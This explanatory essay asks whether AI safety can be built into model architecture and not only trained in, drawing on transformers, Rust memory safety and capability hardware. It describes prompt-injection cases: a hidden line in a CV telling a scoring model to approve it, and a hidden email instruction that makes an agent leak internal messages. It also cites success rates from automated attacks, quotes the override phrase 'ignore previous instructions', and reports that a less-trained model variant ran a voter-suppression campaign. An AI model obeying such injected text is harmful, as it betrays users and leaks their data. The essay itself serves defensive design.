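# Can safety properties be built into AI model architecture rather than trained in?

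## What makes a safety property architectural rather than trained?

Developers make large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, safe mostly by training. They reward the behaviour they want, discourage the rest, and test the result. An architectural safety property is instead built into the structure of the model, or into the ordinary software around it, so that it holds however the training turned out. Computer security specialists have decades of experience with such guarantees, including their drawbacks and how slowly some of them spread. In AI the attempts are few and recent, and judging them requires some knowledge of how a language model works.

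### How a language model works

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple fixed function. The output becomes the next layer's input. The architecture is the fixed part of the network, meaning which calculations exist and what feeds into what. Training sets the weights. Starting from random values, the training program measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and moves every weight a small step that way. It repeats this many thousands of times.

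The teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a network with nine adjustable numbers that is trained to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. After 100,000 training steps from a random start, the network gives a good result in only about one of every three or four runs, so the architecture allows the right answer without ensuring it. A variant of the same network ends in softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Its outputs are positive and add up to 1 in every run, even when the network has learned nothing useful.

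Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its base version used embeddings of 512 numbers. The transformer's central operation is attention, which moves information between tokens. From each token's current numbers, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each also a list of numbers. Comparing one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the model uses these weights to blend the other tokens' values into the token's numbers. The model computes attention weights anew for every text, using queries and keys that depend on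 a different set of weights, the ones adjusted in training. After many layers, a final softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Training a large model usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text and its weights are adjusted to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. For example, in *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on about 51,800 instructions paired with good responses. In reward-based training, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of what users recognise as a model's style of response, including its refusals,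 comes from these later stages.

An AI agent is a language model with tools. A surrounding program carries out model outputs that follow an agreed format as commands, such as running code, opening a page or sending an email, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The owner's instructions and a stranger's web page therefore arrive in the same stream of tokens. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model reads text in data and wrongly obeys it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. An agent can do more damage. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal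 messages. The user asks the agent only to summarise the inbox, but if the attack works, the messages leave the company.

### Properties that hold for every setting of the weights

A property of a model is enforced if it holds for every possible setting of the weights. For example, softmax outputs always add up to 1. A more consequential example is the causal mask, which most language models contain.

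During training, the model processes whole passages at once and must predict each token from those before it. If a position could use later tokens, the model could copy the answer. Vaswani and colleagues prevented this in the part of their model that generates text by setting the score to minus infinity, before the softmax, wherever a position would attend to a later token. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the attention weight is exactly zero. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes the same method as adding a grid of numbers to the scores, with zero where attention is allowed and a very large negative number where it is not. Suppose that in the text "The cat sat down", the second token, "cat", produces the scores in the top row.

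| | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Attention weight without the mask | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Score with the mask | 1 | 2 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Attention weight with the mask | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |

The mask stops later tokens from contributing anything to "cat", even if their raw scores were a million. Without it, "cat" would take most of its information from "sat".

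The guarantee extends from one layer to the whole model. Attention is the only operation in the transformer that carries information between positions; the other layers process each position separately. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own token's embedding. If every position at one layer depends only on its own and earlier tokens, the same is true at the next layer, because attention there draws only on that position and earlier ones. This holds whatever the weights are. It also holds under pressure from training. Reading ahead would be by far the easiest way to lower the training loss, so the model would learn to do it at once if it were possible.

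The guarantee holds only under two conditions. First, the code must do what the formula says. The program in *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) uses minus one billion in place of minus infinity, which is enough in practice because e to that power is too small for the computer to represent and rounds to zero. But extreme weights could push all the permitted scores below minus one billion, and the masked tokens would then receive more attention than the permitted ones. True minus infinity would prevent this. Second, the attacker must not be able to edit the program, since anyone who can edit it can delete the mask. The guarantee does cover an attacker who chooses the input, the training data or even the weights.

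By contrast, Claude declines to write malware because its weights make refusing words likely after such a request. Softmax even rules out a perfect refusal, because it gives every token a probability above zero as long as the scores are finite, so every text has some chance of being produced. Many programs drop the least likely tokens before picking one, but they do so whether or not those tokens are harmful. A refusal can also disappear when the weights change. For testing, Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" variants of its models, which have had less training in harmlessness. In its September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the fully trained model refused to run a simulated social-media campaign to keep voters at home. The helpful-only variant ran it, with a median score of 29.5 out of 32 for execution.

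An attention mask can block later tokens because the program can identify them by counting positions. A designer could not have built that refusal in as a mask, because "harmful request" can't be defined by which computations feed into which others.

### Four grades of guarantee

Claims that a model is "safe by design" cover quite different things, which the following terms keep apart.

| Grade | When the property holds | Example |
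|---|---|---|
| Enforced property | For every setting of the weights | The causal mask: no token reads later tokens |
| Structural aid | When training makes use of a built-in feature that makes the property easier to learn | Embeddings that mark which tokens are data |
| Trained property | When training has produced weights that show it | Refusing to write malware |
| Outside enforcement | Whatever the model outputs, because ordinary software or hardware around it gives the guarantee | An email assistant whose program contains no way to send |

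Structural aids are the easiest to misclassify, because the architecture does enforce part of what they do. ASIDE, the method of Zverev and colleagues, applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token and leaves instruction tokens unchanged, so the same word has a different embedding depending on its role. The paper describes this as enforcing the separation of instructions and data architecturally. That is true of the embeddings, because the rotation happens whatever the model's weights are. But whether the model ignores a command in rotated form depends on what it learned in fine-tuning, and in the paper's tests injected commands succeeded less often but still sometimes worked. By the definition above, obeying only the commands in instruction tokens is therefore still a trained property, supported by a structural aid.

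A safeguard outside the model is not necessarily architectural. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026); Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. In the preceding version, 5.1, the safeguards included classifiers, programs that judge whether a request is dangerous and can block it or pass it to an older model. Such a classifier is itself a trained model. Adding one means an attacker has to get past two trained systems instead of one, but even a very good classifier doesn't provide a guarantee. The email assistant without a send function does, because no string of tokens the model could produce would send a message.

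The grades measure how firmly a property holds, not how valuable it is. A model that obeys its causal mask perfectly can still write malware. Trained refusal sometimes fails, but it addresses the harmful behavior people care about.

### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

For ordinary accidents, a safeguard that works 99% of the time may be good enough. Against an attacker who can try again, the sums look different. Suppose that a defence fails in 1% of attempts and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of surviving one attempt is 0.99, and the chance of surviving a hundred is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. So the chance of at least one failure is

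1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If a defence fails 1% of the time, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% lowers the chance of a success in a hundred attempts to just under 10%, but over a thousand attempts it rises to 63%, and software can automate those attempts. An enforced property has a failure rate of zero, so repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances.

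Real attempts are seldom independent, and the formula often overstates attackers' success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong prompt injections against that older Claude model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance of success, those figures would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The likely reason for the difference is that some tasks are easier to attack than others. If attacks never succeed on half of all tasks and succeed 2% of the time on the other half, the average success rate is still 1%, but a hundred attempts break only about 43% of the tasks, compared with 63% if the rate were 1% on every task. For a given average success rate, variation between tasks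 can only lower the share of tasks that many attempts will break.

The formula errs in the other direction when attackers learn. Anthropic's September 2026 tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, Shade would have succeeded at least once in practically every scenario, but it did so in 27. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, this version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. The 2.68% therefore reflected the first attacker's skill as much as the model's resistance. In both tests, safety classifiers could pass requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but some attacks by the stronger Shade succeeded against Opus 5 itself.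 Anthropic reasonably calls the stronger test highly permissive, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, while real attackers do not know the system they face and risk detection with each try.

Failures are also correlated because every copy of a model has the same weights. A malicious email that works on one agent will probably work on others like it, and the attacker can send it to a thousand inboxes.

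### What computer security brings to the question

Security engineers have long dealt with requirements that something must never happen, even when clever people are trying to make it happen. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder reported that users had found ways to get unauthorised information from every general-purpose system that testers had tried to penetrate. They attributed the difficulty to the negative nature of the requirement. Ordinary use does not reveal the flaws because ordinary users do not look for improper paths. Saltzer and Schroeder had no complete method to offer, so they listed eight design principles. Levchenko (2017) still taught these principles from the original paper in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

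The best known is least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when a permission is misused. An agent that summarises an inbox, for example, needs permission to read mail but not to send it. Another principle is fail-safe defaults, which means refusing access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule usually draws complaints because it blocks something legitimate, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things can let an attacker through unnoticed. Filters for phrases like "ignore previous instructions", which David C warns against, are a present-day example of such a list, and an attacker can keep rewording the phrase to get past them.

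Privilege separation applies least privilege inside a single program. It splits the program so that the part exposed to untrusted input lacks the power to do serious harm. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, did this to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers over a network. One part handles all the network traffic and has no special rights. A small "monitor" keeps the rights and the secret key. When the exposed part needs a digital signature it asks the monitor for one, and never receives the key itself. The monitor checks each request against a table of what is permissible at that stage of the login, and shuts down if the request is not on it. An attacker who takes over the exposed part can still send requests, so the interface between the two needs care. But the separation contained bugs that had previously handed over whole systems, including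 some that nobody knew of when the three wrote it. (Saltzer and Schroeder's own "separation of privilege" is something else, a lock that needs two keys, as on a bank's safe-deposit box.)

This approach is attractive for AI because the exposed part does not have to be trustworthy. Provos and colleagues assumed that the network-facing code would go on having bugs, and a designer can likewise assume that a language model will sometimes obey text it should not.

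Security also has precedents for the confusion of data with instructions. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this, whatever the user types, by sending the command and the user's text separately. In a buffer overflow, too much input spills into neighbouring memory and can end up running as code. Memory safety prevents this by guaranteeing that a program touches only memory it has been given, and only while it holds it. David C nevertheless thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because a database has a boundary between commands and stored text that can be enforced, while a language model only predicts the next token. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that kind, and advises developers to constrain the system's actions with ordinary software outside the model.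 He also cites a rule that a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. An agent reading mail from strangers could then do only what its owner would let a stranger do.

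## What did it take to make memory safety a built-in guarantee?

Most operating systems and web browsers are written in C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to make sure every memory access is valid. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, memory errors account for the overwhelming majority of the previously unknown flaws that Google's Project Zero team has tracked in real attacks. Engineers relied on partial remedies for decades before a structural one became practical for this kind of software.

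### How data ends up running as code

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered bytes that holds both a program's instructions and its data. Nothing in a byte marks it as one or the other. For example, the number 80 is the letter P in a text, and it is also an instruction on Intel-compatible processors. The processor runs whatever it finds at the address it has reached.

Suppose a C function asks for a user's name and sets aside 64 bytes for it. In a simplified layout, the next eight bytes hold the return address, the location of the instruction to run after the function finishes.

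| Bytes | Intended contents | Contents after an attacker enters 72 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | The name | Machine instructions written by the attacker |
| 64–71 | The return address | The address of byte 0 |

C allows the function to copy the input without checking its length. In the resulting buffer overflow, the last eight bytes of the input overwrite the return address. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the start of the "name" and runs the attacker's text as code.

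A use-after-free bug depends on timing instead of length. Suppose a program keeps a record of a logged-in user at address 5000, and one byte of the record shows whether the user is an administrator. The user logs out and the program frees the memory, but another part of the program still holds the address. The program then reuses address 5000 for a message from an attacker. When that other part next looks up the user's record, it reads the attacker's message, and a well-placed byte makes the attacker an administrator. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, describes a bug of the same type in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). One part of Bun could reset a data-compression stream while another was still writing to it.

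### Remedies that left the bugs in place

Programmers first relied on code review, style rules and patching bugs as people reported them. Google's style guide for C++ runs to 31,000 words. Testing later became more systematic. Fuzzing feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes, and sanitisers are test builds that stop a program at its first improper memory access. None of this enforces memory safety, since a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. FFmpeg, a video-processing library, is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, yet in April 2026 *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported a 16-year-old memory bug in it that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed.

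Stack canaries are designed on the assumption that some bugs will survive. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, adds code that places a secret random number, the canary, between the buffer and the return address and checks it before the function finishes. An overflow that runs straight through to the return address also changes the canary, so the program stops. Canaries make attacks harder but don't rule them out, because an attacker who can first read the number can write it back unchanged, and a canary on the return address doesn't prevent a use-after-free.

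Non-executable memory, by contrast, does enforce a property. The operating system marks regions of memory that hold data, and the processor halts the program if it tries to run anything there. In the example above, the jump to byte 0 would fail every time. Attackers responded by filling the overflow with a list of addresses instead of code. Each address pointed to a few useful instructions already in the program, so the processor ran the program's own code in an order its programmers had not intended. The guarantee held, but it covered only injected code, and defenders needed to keep attackers from taking over the program by any route.

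Address randomisation makes such lists harder to write by loading the parts of a program at different memory addresses each time it starts. An attacker who guesses an address wrongly will usually crash the program, but a guess can also be right, and a single bug that reveals an address can remove the protection. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Carlini and his co-authors tested, used one flaw in Linux to read memory and work out the random addresses, then a second to take full control of the machine. The work took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

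Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that these defences also slow execution, shorten battery life and increase memory use, which sometimes kept developers from deploying them.

### Languages that rule the bugs out

Languages such as Java and Python have prevented most of these bugs for decades. They check every array access while the program runs, and a garbage collector frees memory only when no part of the program can reach it any more. That costs time and memory and gives the programmer less control, so the authors of operating systems largely stayed with C and C++. (Another route is to have the processor check memory accesses, as the CHERI and memory-tagging designs do.)

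Rust offers control similar to C's without a garbage collector, because its compiler does most of the checking before the program runs. Every value in Rust has exactly one owner. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value's memory automatically and only once. Code can transfer ownership, after which the compiler rejects any further use of the old name. Code can also borrow a value through references, under two rules. First, a value can have any number of read-only references or a single reference that can change it, but never both at once. Second, no reference may outlast the value. The following program breaks the second rule.

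```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");
let borrowed = &name;      // borrow the name
drop(name);                // free its memory
println!("{borrowed}");    // use it afterwards
```

A C compiler would accept the equivalent code, and the program might work for years, but the Rust compiler reports an error and produces no program. The Rust compiler cannot always tell in advance whether an array index will be in range, so in those cases it adds a check that stops the program if the index is too large. Sumner describes an old off-by-one mistake that survived Bun's translation into Rust. The old build for Linux and macOS would have written past the end of the array, but the Rust build stopped.

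Memory safety in Rust is enforced in nearly the same sense as the causal mask in a language model. It holds for every program the compiler accepts, however careless or hostile its author, as long as the compiler is correct and the program uses only what Rust calls safe code.

Code that controls hardware or calls a C library has to handle raw addresses that the compiler can't check. Rust permits this inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where most of the usual checks still apply but the programmer is responsible for checking the rest. A mistake in such a block can undermine the safety of the whole program. Carlini and colleagues found one in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart on a shared computer. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but a bug in an unsafe operation let one customer's machine write into the host's memory. The model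 did not manage to turn this bug into a working takeover. Confining such operations to `unsafe` blocks reduces the amount of code that people have to check by hand, and they can find all of it by searching for that word.

### The Android record

The best evidence of what Rust achieves in practice comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Google began shifting new Android code towards memory-safe languages around 2019.

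| Year | Memory-safety bugs as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory-safety bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September |

The first two counts come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) and cover the critical and high-severity flaws in Android's security bulletins, whether found by outsiders or by Google staff. Google published the 2024 figures two years after that report. In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

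The share of Android vulnerabilities that involved memory safety fell partly because other vulnerabilities became more common. If the shares and counts cover the same bugs, there were about 70 others in 2019, 158 in 2022 and 114 in 2024. People may have been looking harder for them. The number of memory safety vulnerabilities is therefore better evidence than their share, and it fell by more than four fifths in five years.

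Vander Stoep also compares Android's Rust code with its C and C++ code. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, which is 5,000 times as high. He reports the difference cautiously as "more than 1000x".

The single Rust case, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image decoder. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 8.1 out of 10 and says it could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google caught it before public release. Even on a phone with the flawed code, a kind of defence older than Rust would have kept attackers from using the flaw. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, and any access to a guard page crashes the program.

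One bug is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If bugs turn up independently, a single find in 5 million lines is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million, which would still be some 900 times below the C and C++ figure. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its bugs. If nine out of ten are still undiscovered, the gap would be about 500-fold. The unsafe portion has also had surprisingly few vulnerabilities. It makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, which would have contained around 200 vulnerabilities at the C and C++ rate.

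Vander Stoep also compared the speed of development in Rust and C++. For medium and large changes, Google's engineers had to roll back Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in code review and needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size. The comparison includes only changes by Android platform developers, many of whom work in both languages.

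Even with these precautions, the comparison is not an experiment, because nobody assigned tasks to languages at random. Engineers who volunteer for Rust may be unusually keen or skilled, and a new component is easier to get right than a change to a tangled old one. Google has also invested in Rust and chose what to publish. Any of these factors could explain the 25% difference in review time. They could also explain the fourfold difference in withdrawals, though less easily.

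The memory-safety result is better supported. LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)* quotes the 2022 post's warning that correlation does not necessarily mean causation, and Google's improvements to its C++ code over the same years probably explain some of the fall in the counts. But the comparison of bug densities rests on more than correlation. Anyone can check that the compiler rejects a use-after-free, and no plausible difference in skill between two overlapping groups of engineers would produce a gap of several hundredfold. It is harder to say how large the gap would be at a company with less experienced Rust programmers or more unsafe code.

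### Why changing only the new code worked

Google rewrote little of Android. In 2024 most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages. The counts fell anyway because most vulnerabilities are in code that somebody wrote or changed recently. Older code has been through years of use and testing, and people have already found and fixed many of its bugs. Google describes the process as exponential decay. If λ is the average time a vulnerability survives, then after t years

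density = density when new × e^(−t/λ).

In Android and the Chromium browser, λ is about 2.5 years, so the density in five-year-old code is e^(−2) times that in new code, a 7.4-fold reduction. A large study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which give a 3.4-fold reduction over five years. At Android's rate, if a team stopped adding memory bugs, about a third of the remaining ones would disappear each year without any code being rewritten.

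Google also simulated a more gradual change, in which the code base doubles every six years and new development takes ten years to move to safe languages. Memory vulnerabilities dropped sharply by the end of the simulation, even though there was more unsafe code than at the start. By the same reasoning, rewriting old code is a poor use of effort, because old code has the fewest bugs left. Google instead funded work to make it easy for Rust and C++ to call each other, including a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation.

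Other large projects have taken the same approach. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that about 120,000 of the Linux kernel's 31 million lines (0.39%) are in Rust, but new drivers for some parts of the kernel must now be written in Rust. Microsoft has rewritten small pieces of Windows in Rust and has no plan to convert the rest.

### AI and the old code

The decay formula uses lifetimes that could be estimated only from bugs somebody had found, a weakness that mattered little until recently. Bugs too subtle for any human or fuzzer to find are missing from the data, however long they have been in the code.

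AI models have started to find such bugs. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let a remote attacker crash the machine. They also reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities in other software, over 99% of which were still unpatched in April 2026. *Mythos and Legends* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found 22 security bugs with one Claude model and 271 with Mythos. Old C code may therefore be considerably less safe than its record suggests, at least against attackers with comparable models.

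The effect on the case for rewriting is less obvious, because defenders can use the models too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, was unimpressed with Mythos. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he says that earlier AI tools had led to more fixes and that new bugs are slowly becoming harder to find, as one would expect if repeated scans were using up the supply. For a well-maintained project like curl, scanning and fixing may be enough to stay ahead of attackers. But scanning can't show that no bugs remain, and a lot of old code has no maintainer to act on the reports.

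Meanwhile AI has made rewriting much cheaper. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) cites a test on 100 C projects in which the best model succeeded on 15%, or 37% when it could repair its own errors. In May 2026 Sumner moved all of Bun to Rust in 11 days. Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer much as C does. He used about 64 copies of Claude at a time, with one copy translating each piece of code and two others checking it for mistakes. At list prices this cost around $165,000, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that doing it by hand would have taken three engineers a year, during which they could have fixed nothing else, so they would never have done it. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and developed Claude, but the Rust version has been in daily use since June in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

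Bun was a favourable case because its test suite had over a million checks and was written in a third language, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. Anthropic acknowledges that most projects have no comparable test suite. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, adds that such a project needs an engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will go. Even with those tests, the rewrite introduced 19 known bugs. Most came from lines that look alike in the two languages but behave differently. One such line both carried out a step and checked that it had worked. Rust removes that kind of check from the finished product, so the step was no longer carried out.

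A faithful translation also keeps the old design. Bun's new code has about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, many of them for calls to C and C++ libraries that Bun still contains. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, part of a US defence research programme on converting C to Rust, explains that a safe translation of a C library usually changes how other programs must call the library. Existing callers then need a wrapper to keep working, and the wrapper often needs unsafe code.

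Developers without a test suite like Bun's have other ways to check a translation. Google's security team used AI to translate giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, into Rust. It compared the two versions by differential fuzzing, which feeds both the same inputs and looks for different results. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the library kept its speed in Rust but that the translation still needed human oversight. The company Runtime Verification gets a stronger guarantee for small pieces of Linux by having a proof checker confirm that the Rust version is free of a class of bugs on every possible input. The think tank IFP, which wants to secure 100 million lines of critical code through AI translation, considers human review the main bottleneck now.

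The advice to leave old code alone is weaker than it was in 2024, because more of the bugs in old code can now be found and rewrites are less expensive. Translation now looks worthwhile for exposed code with good tests, such as a library that reads untrusted files, but it could easily add more bugs than it removes in obscure code with poor tests.

### The errors that remain

Linux's two best-known maintainers disagree about how much Rust will help the kernel. According to Botmonster Tech, Linus Torvalds says Rust fixes a few easy bugs and does nothing about logic errors. Greg Kroah-Hartman thinks it would have caught 80% of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. Both could be right if most vulnerabilities are easy mistakes and the rest include some of the worst.

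In 2025 Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, began replacing its basic file commands, which programmers had developed in C over some 40 years, with a new set in Rust called uutils. Before relying on the new commands in a long-term release, it hired the security firm Zellic to examine the code. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues over two rounds. Coopersmith (2026), in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, relays Zellic's summary of the first round, which rated seven of its 73 findings critical.

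None of the 113 Rust bugs was a memory-safety bug, while the C versions have continued to have them, including a buffer overflow in 2026. Matthias Endler goes through the Rust bugs in corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*. The largest group were timing bugs, in which a command would check or delete the file at a path and then write to the same path in a second step. Between the two steps, an attacker could put a link there to the system's password file, which the command would then overwrite. Because of such bugs, Ubuntu kept the C versions of the copy, move and delete commands until October 2026.

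Another bug was in the command that changes file permissions, which has a safeguard against changing the entire system at once. The Rust version applied the safeguard only if the user typed the root directory as "/", so typing "/../", which means the same place, bypassed it. Some other mistakes came from the rewriting itself. The old `kill` command treats "-1" as a signal number and requires the user to specify which program to send it to. The new one treated it as an instruction to stop every program the user could reach.

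Rust's compiler can detect a use-after-free because the language defines exactly what it means to own, borrow and free memory. No such definition exists for which file a programmer meant, or for what a user expects "-1" to do. Endler fixed the permissions command by resolving the path to its true location before comparing it with "/", but the compiler also accepts the program without that fix.

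## Why has capability hardware taken so long to spread?

The timing bugs in Ubuntu's Rust file commands were dangerous because the commands ran with administrator rights while someone else could choose the file. Capabilities were designed to address that kind of mistake. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The idea dates from 1966. Processors that apply it to memory can also stop buffer overflows in existing C programs with few code changes. Yet in 2026 most organisations working with such processors were still evaluating them.

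### The confused deputy

The standard example, described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own file in SYSX, so it had permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the customers' billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered SYSX, and allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

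Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and it couldn't specify which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. By then the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Tymshare's system relied on access lists, as most systems still do. The system records who may use each file, and when a program supplies a file name, it checks whether that program has permission. The name can therefore come from one party and the permission from another. A capability combines the two. Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have passed it another for the output file. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no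 capability for it to pass on, and could not use the file's name instead.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that the two schemes are fundamentally different, though people have often treated them as different ways of writing down the same permissions. With capabilities, a compiler could still mix up the two it holds and write the statistics to the user's file, but it could not reach the billing file with either. An AI agent that reads a stranger's email while holding all of its owner's permissions is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler.

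### What went wrong with the Intel 432

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, the 1966 paper that introduced capabilities, gave each process a list of them. In *CHERI with a Linux on top*, a report on a talk by Carl Shaw of the chip designer Codasip, Edge (2025) writes that every memory access had to go through this list, which was slow. Engineers still built capability machines. The British company Plessey sold one that the military used for routing messages, and Cambridge University's CAP project ran from 1970 to 1977. Levy (1984), in *Capability Based Computer Systems*, calls CAP the first successful university implementation of capability hardware. IBM sold a related design, the System/38, to businesses, and its descendants are still on the market.

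Intel made the most ambitious attempt with the iAPX 432, which it began in 1975 and released in 1981. Everything in the 432 was a protected object, including running programs and the processors themselves, and software could reach an object only through a capability. According to *The complex history of intel i960 risc* (2023), the 432 was years late, ran slower than even the 8086 that Intel had designed as a stopgap, and hardly sold.

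On small test programs, the Intel 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX 11/780, a popular minicomputer. Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues investigated why in *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (1985). They ran such programs on Intel's own simulator, which showed what the chip was doing in every clock cycle. Colwell published a fuller analysis in 1988, which Smotherman summarises in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*.

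| Cause | Effect | Part of the capability design? |
|---|---|---|
| A compiler that did almost no optimisation | 25–35% of throughput lost | Partly: it changed protected environments more often than necessary |
| No data cache, no data registers and a narrow connection to memory | 25–40% of the processor's time spent waiting | No |
| A new protected environment for every procedure call | One benchmark would run 20% faster with unprotected calls where appropriate | Yes |
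| Instructions of irregular length, from 6 to 321 bits | 3% of time lost | No |

The effects overlap, so they can't simply be added up. The 1988 study estimated that even with a better compiler and better hardware, the 432's treatment of objects would make it two to three times slower. If that factor is part of the original 10 to 20, the other design choices account for a factor of roughly 3 to 10. This division is crude because the VAX was a very different machine, but it attributes more of the slowdown to ordinary engineering than to capabilities.

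Colwell concluded that the 432 was slow because of some basic design mistakes. Cantrill (2008), in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, admires the analysis but thinks it puts too little blame on the concept, because the object model took up so much of the chip that Intel left out caches and registers. Shaw, in the talk that Edge reports, mainly blames the extra steps needed to reach memory. Colwell had tested a version of that explanation. The 432 stored four recently used addresses and had to work through seven levels of tables to find any other, but in the simulations this did little to slow it. The simulations are better evidence of what made the 432 slow than anyone's general impression, but they can't settle Cantrill's point about why Intel left out caches and registers. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) reports a hobbyist's benchmark on a working 432 that suggests its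 reputation is not entirely deserved.

Even a slowdown of two or three times would probably have made the product fail. To sell, a capability processor had to avoid most of that slowdown and also run the software buyers already had.

### How CHERI works

An ordinary pointer is just a number, the address of something in memory. A program can produce one by arithmetic, and if an attacker's input overwrites a pointer, the processor will use the new number just as it would have used the old one.

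CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) replaces these numbers with capabilities. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International have been developing it since 2010, at first with money from the US defence research agency DARPA. *CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes a 128-bit capability. Half of the bits hold the address. The other half hold permissions, such as read, write and execute, and the bounds, which are the lowest and highest addresses the capability can reach. Two full addresses would not fit in that space, so CHERI compresses the bounds, which means very large objects have to start and end at round addresses. Because the bounds are stored with the pointer, the processor doesn't have to look them up in a list.

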